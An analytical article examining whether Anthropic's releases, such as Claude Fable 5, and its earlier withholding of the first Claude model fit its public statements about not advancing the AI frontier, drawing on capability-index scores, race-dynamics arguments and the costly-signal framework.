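# Anthropic's changing stance on advancing the AI frontier

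## What does it mean to advance the AI frontier?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Researchers who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 under Dario Amodei, who is still its chief executive. They worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic released Claude to the public in early 2023 and went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

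A company that builds powerful AI in order to make it safe may also hasten the dangers it worries about. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, which narrowly outscored every earlier public model on a composite index of AI capability. That November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws to limit the pace of the whole industry. Whether these positions are consistent, and whether Anthropic broke a promise, depends a good deal on the meaning of "advancing the frontier", a phrase people have used in several different ways.

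### The frontier and its measurement

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time. A company may have a stronger model than any it has released, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, can be below the true one by an amount outsiders don't know.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compiles the best-known single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as mathematics or coding, into one score for each model. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's index value to its expected score on the test. An easy test is little use for distinguishing strong models, because they all get close to full marks, and a very hard test is little use for distinguishing weak ones. Putting many overlapping tests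 on one scale allows Epoch to compare models released years apart.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126 on this scale, and Claude Fable 5 scores about 162. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without that ability, the pace was 6 points a year.

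### Training, releasing, demonstrating, publishing

A company can advance the frontier by training a more capable model, releasing it, demonstrating it, or publishing the research behind it. People arguing about Anthropic most often misunderstand each other when one means training a model and another means releasing it.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In 2019, while still at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's founders showed that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern they called scaling laws. A company can therefore expect a larger pretraining run to produce a more capable model long before there is a product to test, which is why the timing of pretraining matters. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced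 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The delay did not change the Claude models already on sale.

A trained model still raises the highest level of capability anyone has reached, even if it is never released. It can also speed up development of the next model if staff use it to write code or run experiments. Anthropic saw early signs of this as far back as 2023, when code models made its researchers more productive. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic set itself an experimental 14-day wait between training each new model and using it for research on the next model's capabilities. Such a wait makes sense only if internal use can advance the frontier without a release.

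A general release makes a model available to any customer, while a limited release restricts it to selected partners. A general release moves the public frontier, gives rivals a product to match, and earns the developer revenue for its next training run.

Demonstrating a model means showing outsiders what it can do without giving them access to it, such as through a video, a table of test results, or a private session for investors. Rivals learn that a capability is possible, which can be enough to persuade them to spend money on pursuing it too. If the company publishes its research, they can also learn how to achieve it. A published training method can help every other laboratory build better models, even if the company that published it never builds a strong one.

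Anthropic drew these distinctions itself in *Core views on AI safety* in 2023. Its policy on publishing capabilities research was generally to avoid it, and its policy on demonstrations was to be thoughtful even when nothing was published. It separately explained why it had used the first Claude for safety research before deploying it.

A company can do one of the four acts without doing the others. Suppose an invented company, Halden, finishes a model in January that scores 140 on a capability index, when the best released model scores 134. Halden keeps the model on its own servers, where its researchers spend months checking whether it deceives them. No customer gets access, no journalist or investor sees it work, and no paper describes how Halden trained it. The public frontier stays at 134. In August a rival releases a model that scores 141, and in September Halden starts selling its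 own model, which still scores 140.

Halden built the most capable model in the world, but none of its releases raised the public frontier. Someone who believes that safety research needs frontier models will think Halden behaved well. A sceptic will ask how anyone outside the company could have checked, and whether the engineers really went eight months without using such a useful tool.

### Behind, level, ahead

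The other source of confusion is how far a company's models are behind or ahead of the existing frontier. A company can stay behind the frontier, stay at it, advance it slightly, or advance it "meaningfully", and Epoch's figures include an example of each.

Claude 2 was behind the frontier when it came out in July 2023. It scores 119.5, while GPT-4, then four months old, scores 126.2. Claude Opus 4.6 was at the frontier when it came out in February 2026. It scores 155.0, and the best model from before that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scores 155.1. OpenAI released a model that scores 156.2 on the same day as Opus 4.6. Claude 3 Opus advanced the public frontier slightly in early 2024, with a score of 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, is the clearest case of a jump that most people would call meaningful. It scores 136.6, and the previous record was 130.0.

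The word "meaningfully" matters because of a disputed conversation. Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post adds that this was never a hard public commitment. Read literally, the phrase covers only launches, so Halden could have made the same promise and kept it throughout that January.

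Testing whether a launch was "meaningful" is much harder. Epoch publishes a 90% interval for most scores to allow for measurement error. The interval for Claude 3 Opus runs from 122.1 to 128.9 and the one for GPT-4 from 120.8 to 130.1, so the 0.3-point lead may not be real. Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and their intervals also overlap almost entirely. At 6 points a year for the earlier pair and 14 for the later, each lead equals about three weeks of ordinary progress.

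Leads have become short, so three weeks is a fair part of a typical stay at the top. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus displaced it, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This turnover also makes it difficult to stay at the frontier without ever going first. A company that releases a top-level model every few months will sometimes take the lead simply because of timing, unless it deliberately holds models back.

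The scale itself is also questionable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, another forum post, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. If a model's chance of outscoring a rival on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, it has taken two equal steps on a rating scale, but its mathematical ability may not have grown by the same amount each time. A gain of two index points in 2024 may therefore be a bigger or smaller improvement than a gain of two points in 2026.

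A single number also hides differences between skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, treats capability as one quantity for simplicity, while acknowledging that this assumption is false. A model can lead in coding but trail in mathematics, and a release that barely raises the index may still be a large advance for programmers. Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index then overstates what those models can do.

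If the worry is that a launch will spur competitors, "meaningfully" may refer to what they do afterwards rather than to the size of the improvement. A modest improvement with loud marketing could then matter more than a large one that nobody notices.

A commitment that outsiders could check would include a measure, a margin and the models used for comparison. For example, it could rule out releasing a model more than two ECI points above the best model on sale that day. The phrase Moskovitz remembered includes none of these. Claude 2 clearly did not breach it, and a jump like o1-mini's would be hard to excuse under it. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 are less clear, and reasonable people can disagree about them based on the same scores.

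### Race dynamics

Advancing the frontier is a concern because one developer's progress or release may push its rivals to move faster. This process is usually called "race dynamics".

In theory, when a company releases a model that beats its rivals' models, customers start to switch, and investors and job candidates take notice. The rivals now know that the new level is attainable and that people will pay for it, so they put more money and staff into catching up, and they may cut safety testing short to release sooner. When they catch up, the first company loses its lead and comes under the same pressure. A secret model has little of this effect because rivals cannot react to a model they have not heard of, although employees who change jobs may tell them about it.

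Anthropic warned early on, in *Core views on AI safety*, that rapid progress may trigger competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. Three years later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute.

It is far less certain how much any single release speeds up progress. The rapid turnover at the top of Epoch's index is consistent with a race, but also with each company following its own schedule. A rival's launch seven weeks earlier cannot have prompted a model that takes many months to plan and train, though it could have brought forward the release date. Releases probably have a stronger effect through budgets, because a competitor's success persuades investors to pay for a larger training run that produces results a year or more later. That effect is difficult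 to trace to one model.

Pressure from a strong competitor may also do some good. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post about the 2024 launch, argues that Anthropic's presence at the frontier has improved OpenAI's commitments and its research on alignment (the work of making models do what their makers intend). The post also raises the possibility that OpenAI invests less in alignment than it would with a larger lead. Amodei makes a similar case for a "race to the top", in which a leading company with good safety practices pressures others to copy them, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

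Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, took up that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices far too weak to make that worthwhile. He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still push others to improve their safety practices. The disagreement is therefore about whether the extra influence a company gains by leading outweighs the time everyone loses because it leads, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

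In September 2023, Anthropic tried to restrain itself with rules fixed in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that other leading companies then issued their own versions. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained the change in an interview quoted by Futurism, saying that unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead".

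### Key dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Core views on AI safety* |
| April 2023 | The press reports on Anthropic's pitch deck for investors |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic announces the Claude 3 models |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
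| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its public share prospectus |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* |

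## Why did Anthropic withhold its first Claude model in 2022?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it from the public until March 2023. Many people in AI safety took this as a sign that the company would put caution ahead of money. Anthropic's reasons are harder to establish than the delay, because most of what outsiders know about them comes from statements it made after ChatGPT had shown how popular such a product could be.

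### From training to launch

Anthropic had only about 40 staff in April 2022, when it announced a $580 million funding round to pay for infrastructure for studying increasingly powerful models, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

After training Claude, Anthropic prioritised safety research with the model over deploying it. Its safety research in this period included red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model behave badly, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles with less human feedback. Anthropic argued that Constitutional AI can only work on large models, so it had a use for a model like Claude even without customers.

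The date of the decision is less clear. In his 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Billy Perrigo placed it in the summer of 2022, just after training finished and about three months before ChatGPT came out, which suggests late August. The two dates would be consistent if the later stages of training continued into the summer.

At first, only Anthropic's staff seem to have used Claude. By mid-November, rumours of it had reached OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources, OpenAI already had two chat projects under way, and its officials had at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard about Anthropic's chatbot, he reportedly told staff to get a competing product ready as fast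 as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later, on 30 November 2022, and had more than 100 million users by early February.

Anthropic launched Claude publicly on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Customers could use it through a chat window or an API, which lets programmers build a model into their own software. Early partners included Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day.

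### The rule behind the release

Six days before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it was releasing Claude because the gap between the model and "the public state of the art" had become "smaller".

This implies a rule of holding a model back while it is well ahead of anything the public can use, and releasing it once others have caught up. The rule restricts releases but not training. It also makes the timing depend on rivals, so if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, Anthropic might have withheld Claude for much longer. The rule only slows the industry down if every company near the front follows it, because once one company releases such a model, the others are free to release theirs.

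Anthropic wrote that the gap was smaller, not that it had closed, so Claude could still have been slightly ahead of ChatGPT at the time. Some readers then understood the sentence that way. If they were right, Anthropic was willing to advance the public frontier a little, but not a lot. GPT-4 launched six days later, which left the question with little practical importance. Anthropic was also explaining its decision about only one model, and did not promise to treat later models the same way.

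### Later accounts

Amodei later explained more fully, in Perrigo's profile, that he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Perrigo wrote that Anthropic used the extra time to continue its internal safety testing, and that the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

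In February 2026 he told the story again on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, as NDTV reported. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build these systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to release its own. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months. He called it "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it.

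Amodei also said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. Claude's lead over publicly available models may therefore have been larger than its lead over rivals' internal models. He described this as a "one-time overhang", meaning a temporary edge that Anthropic chose not to use. Two months after the podcast, Anthropic restricted access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview, this time because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

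Amodei probably didn't add the race motive in hindsight. Anthropic didn't mention a race in its 2023 sentence about Claude, but in the same paragraph it said it did not wish to speed up progress. By October 2023, outside researchers were also crediting Anthropic with wanting to avoid AI hype. The commercial cost is a more significant addition. Anthropic didn't mention it when explaining the decision in 2023, and it makes the decision look much more impressive.

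Whether withholding Claude gained the world a few months depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic could have launched Claude in late August, holding it back delayed the public race by about three months. But if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 had it never heard about Claude. In that case, building Claude and failing to keep it secret brought the race forward by three to four months. Both estimates are rough, and the March date was only an option that OpenAI officials had considered, but withholding Claude may have only offset the effect of building it.

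Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry so that companies no longer faced this problem. The comparison fits the result, since Anthropic held back and OpenAI took the market. It fits OpenAI's reasoning less well, because Reuters reported that OpenAI hurried because it expected Anthropic to launch. If Anthropic had credibly assured OpenAI that Claude would stay private, OpenAI might have lost that reason to hurry, but it might also have been tempted to take a market that nobody else was serving.

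### The costly-signal argument

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how a company can make such an assurance believable. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

Any company can say it cares about safety, so outsiders learn very little from the statement alone. CSET therefore recommended looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that cause the sender to lose something if it fails to follow through. A company that cares mostly about revenue will not give up much of it to look careful, so if a company does, outsiders can infer that it values something else more.

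The paper describes four kinds of costly signal:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment, so that backing down is embarrassing or politically expensive.
- **Sunk costs:** paying from the start, for example by building facilities to test models.
- **Installment costs:** taking on a price that falls due later, such as continuing checks on AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that people can interpret.

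Toner and her co-authors counted Claude's delay as an installment cost because each month without a release meant possible revenue that Anthropic could not recover later. They thought the company had made its commitment to safety more credible by waiting until a rival released a similarly capable product. They wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause. They compared the delay favourably with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks published at launch. The comparison reportedly annoyed Altman.

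A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on what a less careful company would have done. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company would delay its model with a probability of 80%, and a careless one with a probability of 20%. When the observer sees a delay, the chance that the company is careful rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

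Now suppose that a careless company would also have delayed 60% of the time, perhaps because its product was unfinished. The chance becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%,

which is barely better than the observer's starting guess. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls a related property "fakeability": how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Delays are fairly easy to fake in this sense, because a principled delay and an ordinary one look the same from outside.

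As a signal, the delay could not reassure OpenAI when reassurance would have helped most. Altman had apparently heard rumours about Anthropic's chatbot when he was deciding whether to rush out ChatGPT, but Anthropic did not publish its reasons for holding Claude back until almost four months later. The delay did later influence others, as Perrigo found that it led many people in AI safety to give Amodei more credibility than other AI leaders. This fits two points in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, that some signals are unintentional and that how a developer reveals a capability matters, as well as whether it does.

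### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic may have withheld Claude because it wasn't ready. The best evidence is the 104 days between ChatGPT's launch and Claude's. If Anthropic had held Claude back only for fear of starting a race, it could have released it in December, after OpenAI had started one. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, though it had other chat projects to build on. Anthropic may have needed the time to turn a research model into a service that customers could rely on.

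However, Perrigo reported that the team was in awe of Claude in the summer of 2022, and he described ChatGPT as a similar product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", not a finished product, and Anthropic could probably have done the same with Claude. Unfinished safety testing is both a sign of caution and an ordinary reason for a product to be late. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that Claude was too weak to release, but not to establish how much of the delay came from unfinished work.

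Anthropic might also have withheld Claude because it lacked computing power. Every conversation with a chatbot uses expensive chips, and a company of 40 or 50 people would have struggled to serve 100 million users. But this only explains avoiding a mass launch, since Anthropic could have offered Claude to a handful of business customers using far fewer chips. Amodei doesn't mention a shortage in either of his accounts, and Anthropic had just raised $580 million. A shortage is therefore a weak explanation for withholding Claude entirely, though it may have made waiting easier.

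The strongest objection to the costly-signal argument is that Anthropic may not have known what it was giving up. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that when the founders started the company, they had no idea how or when they would make money. OpenAI doesn't seem to have foreseen the size of the market either, since it was in no hurry to launch a chatbot until it heard about Anthropic's. If nobody expected a chatbot to be worth billions, withholding one in August 2022 was a much smaller sacrifice than it looked a year later.

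Perrigo wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, but he was writing almost two years later. Amodei's stated fear that Claude would start an arms race is better evidence. He must have expected Claude to impress people, and an impressive product is usually worth money. But he could have expected rival laboratories to react without expecting 100 million users in two months. Amodei probably knew that he was giving up something valuable, but not that it might be worth billions. If so, the delay is a real signal, but a weaker one than the later figure suggests.

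Withholding the model also did less lasting commercial harm than it seemed to have done in 2024. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Reuters. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses using its models through the API. The consumer market that he thinks Anthropic lost therefore mattered less to it than to OpenAI. By October 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026), although OpenAI says that Anthropic's accounting method inflates its figures.

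The credibility of the 2022 decision as a signal depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it made the choice, so neither this recovery nor ChatGPT's success changes it. The best evidence of that expectation would be a launch plan or revenue forecast from the summer of 2022, before anyone knew how ChatGPT would do.

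## What did Anthropic say in public about the frontier before 2024?

Anthropic's leaders were already discussing the frontier in public in spring 2022, when they trained the first version of Claude. One early account is the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (4 March 2022). The institute is a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

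The host asked how the company's safety work fitted into race dynamics. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed large models to study them, but that it "shouldn't be racing ahead", building models far bigger than those of other organisations, or trying to create excitement about giant models or the latest advances. He wanted to do safety research on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

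He described a company near the frontier but not ahead of it. He didn't say how close it needed to be, and he said Anthropic should avoid building models that were "way bigger", which doesn't rule out somewhat bigger ones. Later in the interview he said that Anthropic might deploy something and would learn from doing so. Daniela described a case where Anthropic would instead hold back a profitable model to do more safety research. Being a public benefit corporation would then help protect it from shareholders who wanted the money. Anthropic held back Claude a few months later.

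### Why safety research might need frontier models

Anthropic gave a fuller justification a year later in *Core views on AI safety*, which begins with a forecast. In a footnote, the company guessed that the computation used for the largest models might grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years, compared with about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated, not the ones it hoped for.

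If such models were coming, Anthropic argued, an organisation that put safety first had to work on the most advanced ones. It gave four reasons:

- Many of the most serious dangers might only arise in models near human level, and researchers can't make much progress on them without such models.
- Some safety methods only work on large models. One is debate, in which two models argue with each other and a person judges the result.
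- Researchers who worry about future models need to know how safety problems and methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence of it, which Anthropic expected to come only from work with large models.

In another footnote, Anthropic said that API access to another company's models was not enough, because it also wanted to examine models' internal workings and retrain them. It concluded that it had to develop the models itself.

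Dario Amodei had given an example of a sudden change in the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute. As language models get bigger, their average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear much more abruptly. A model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while a model with a hundred billion got the sum right 70 or 80% of the time. If a dangerous skill appeared the same way, researchers with only the smaller model would have nothing to study.

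These are good reasons to use large models, but only some of them call for a model at the frontier. Researchers comparing how problems change with size need a range of models, most of them well below the best. Debate requires models that can argue coherently, which a model a year behind the best might be able to do. The strongest reason to stay close to the frontier is that new dangers might appear near human level, and a company far behind could not study them until others had built the models. But the company would not have to reach that level first. Anthropic itself objected only to the most safety-conscious researchers being stuck with systems "far behind the frontier".

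The argument also justifies training models better than it justifies selling them. Anthropic came closest to arguing for products when it said that a safety organisation needs experience in quickly building the latest research into real systems.

### The trade-off

Anthropic acknowledged that this strategy could backfire. It wrote that it "must make every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, but also that too much caution would slow down research it considered vital. It called the choice a balancing act and gave no rule for making it. It did plan to publish commitments, in terms outsiders could understand, to develop models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later it published the Responsible Scaling Policy.

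"Must make every effort" is stronger language than anything Anthropic wrote about its own releases, but it applies to dangerous technologies. Anthropic ended the essay by saying that it did not think the systems then available were an imminent concern. It launched Claude the following week, which was consistent with both statements.

Speeding up AI would affect every safety researcher, including those at other organisations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the point with a simple case: if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Suppose that the field makes safety progress at a rate *r* per month, and that each level of capability lasts for *T* months before a better model arrives. The progress at that level is

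*r* × *T*.

If Anthropic's presence at the frontier cut *T* from 12 months to 10, *r* would have to rise by 20% across the whole field to keep the total the same. These numbers are invented for illustration. Anthropic argued that frontier access raises *r*, but it did not estimate by how much, or how much its own work might reduce *T*.

### What the key sentence covers

The sentence about not wishing to advance AI comes much later in the essay, where Anthropic sorts its research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work.

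Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publication.

In context, the sentence gives a reason for a publication policy. It cannot mean that Anthropic would avoid building more capable models, because the same paragraph describes research that improves the company's models. The policy also allows exceptions, since Anthropic only "generally" kept this work private. The promise to be thoughtful about demonstrations is weaker still, because Anthropic could keep it and still go ahead with a demonstration.

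The wording also refers to the rate of progress, which differs from the level of capability. If Anthropic released a record-setting model a week before a rival released an equally good one, it would raise the public frontier but might barely change the field's pace.

But if Anthropic chose not to publish because it did not want faster progress, it had the same reason to be careful about releases that would push rivals to move faster. Readers therefore understandably took the sentence as a sign of general restraint, though Anthropic had stated only a motive and had not committed to a broader policy.

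### The three scenarios

The right amount of restraint depended on how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic described three possibilities. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are mostly enough, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

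If the pessimistic view were right, Anthropic saw its role as collecting evidence that safety methods don't work and sounding the alarm. In a slightly less bleak case, the world might focus on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. But a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone builds a very powerful system, so Anthropic wrote that it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

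*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's writings committed it to act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true. The word "always" supports that reading. But acting as if the scenario might be true is less demanding than acting as if it is true. It could involve mild or strict precautions, and Anthropic never said which it had in mind.

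In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, an Anthropic employee wrote that staff views averaged out to roughly equal odds for the three scenarios, with little evidence to move them from that starting point. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and said nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against catastrophe. But the employee also said Anthropic's research was, for the time being, more invested in optimistic scenarios, because it was easier to raise the chance of success there, perhaps from 20% to 30%.

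Another participant objected that this approach could justify building bigger models whatever the evidence, because scaling up does little harm if safety is easy, and Anthropic still wants large models to warn others with if safety is nearly impossible. The critic wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, arguing that a company isn't ready to build a model that it expects to be surprised by.

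Amodei thought researchers needed bigger models because sudden changes made it impossible to predict what those models would do, but his critic thought the same unpredictability was a reason to wait. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* says that Anthropic staff expected some continuity, because even the abrupt changes they had seen tended to take place over roughly tenfold increases in computing power, though they did not rule out much faster changes. The critic has a point about the essay, because it lists no result that would make Anthropic stop.

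### What Amodei said after ChatGPT

In August 2023, Amodei discussed the frontier with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. By then ChatGPT had been out for nine months and Anthropic was selling Claude 2. Amodei accepted that the company's work had downsides as well as benefits, but he thought Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it had not caused the big acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023. He suggested that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else.

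He then said that once the ecosystem had changed, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". The aim was to find the actions with the smallest downsides and biggest benefits, which called for different strategies at different times. Being "on the frontier" is more ambitious than being "reasonably close to state of the art", his phrase from 2022. His explanation suggests that he had always seen Anthropic's position as a strategy it could revise, and he did not present the difference as a broken rule.

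His account of the acceleration is fair as far as public releases go, since OpenAI chose to launch ChatGPT. It leaves out the possibility that rumours about Claude had made OpenAI hurry. A participant in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had made a similar guess with about 30% confidence. Another replied with a ranking of what a developer can do, from least to most likely to speed up AI:

1. Build nothing.
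2. Build a model and keep it completely secret.
3. Build a model that competitors find out about.
4. Create public hype with demonstrations.
5. Release the model to customers.

Anthropic had reached the third step on this scale before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI went straight to the fifth. The first participant's guess and Amodei's defence can therefore both be true. A third participant warned that an action can be very bad even if others on the list are worse.

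Patel also asked what would happen when training became much more expensive. He put the cost of the leading models of the day at around $100 million, which Amodei agreed was the right order of magnitude, and asked about $10 billion training runs in two or three years. Amodei saw three choices:

- **Fall behind:** if staying on the frontier was impossible or cost too much, Anthropic could work with less advanced models. He thought that this would have some value, but doubted that it would be much or that the company would learn fast enough.
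- **Keep up:** Anthropic could find a way to pay and accept the trade-offs. He considered these better than they looked because of the race to the top. He said that Anthropic used to compete for recruits with its research on models' inner workings, and that other companies eventually took up the subject.
- **Slow down:** models of that size might bring a real chance of serious danger. One company, several companies or a government might then decide not to scale up as fast as they could, which Anthropic would support.

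Amodei hoped for a slowdown because it would spare Anthropic from choosing between the other two options. He did not say how dangerous models would have to be before Anthropic slowed down alone. He also thought little of research on weaker models, which made falling behind the least attractive option. He told Patel that for two models to hold a useful debate, they might need to be at the frontier or even beyond it on some topics.

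In 2022 he said that universities could do some of the research into models' inner workings without large models. By 2023 he thought that even this work depended on scale more than he had expected, partly because OpenAI had used a powerful model to help explain a weaker one. If safety research increasingly depends on strong models, the case for staying at the frontier becomes stronger, even if staying there gets more expensive.

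### The statements compared

| Date | Speaker | Quotation | Act concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2022 | Dario Amodei, to the Future of Life Institute | "shouldn't be racing ahead" | Training |
| 4 March 2022 | Dario Amodei, to the Future of Life Institute | "ramp up excitement or hype" (something to avoid) | Demonstration |
| 4 March 2022 | Dario Amodei, to the Future of Life Institute | "We could deploy something" | Release |
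| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" | Publication |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" | Demonstration |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | "only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold if safety standards can be met" | Training (a planned commitment) |
| August 2023 | Dario Amodei, to Patel | "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier" | Not specified |
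| August 2023 | Dario Amodei, to Patel | "if it costs too much to stay on the frontier, then we shouldn't" | Training |

None of these statements rules out releasing the best model in the world. The remarks about training come closest to setting a limit, but they concern models much bigger than anyone else's, models that fail safety standards, and models that Anthropic can't afford.

### Early objections

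A policy of keeping capabilities research private works only if a company can distinguish that research from safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had already called this problem "capabilities externalities", meaning increases in a model's general ability as a side effect of other work. Because a method can make a model both safer and more powerful, the paper recommends judging safety research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities.

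The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to be offensive and also a much better product. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often debated whether RLHF was "really" safety research, and answered that it was. Amodei was less definite, telling Patel that alignment and capabilities were often hard to distinguish.

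One reader of the essay pointed out that RLHF and similar methods had probably contributed a lot to Claude, which Anthropic had held back, yet its classification put them in the research it was willing to publish. Even work on understanding models could advance capabilities. Stanford researchers had just published Hyena, a more efficient design for language models, and had credited research into models' inner workings as an inspiration. Anthropic replied that it weighed each paper's safety benefit against the risk of acceleration, rather than treating any field as automatically safe to publish, and had a formal review for difficult cases. That is more careful than the three categories suggest, but outsiders could not check how the company made those judgements.

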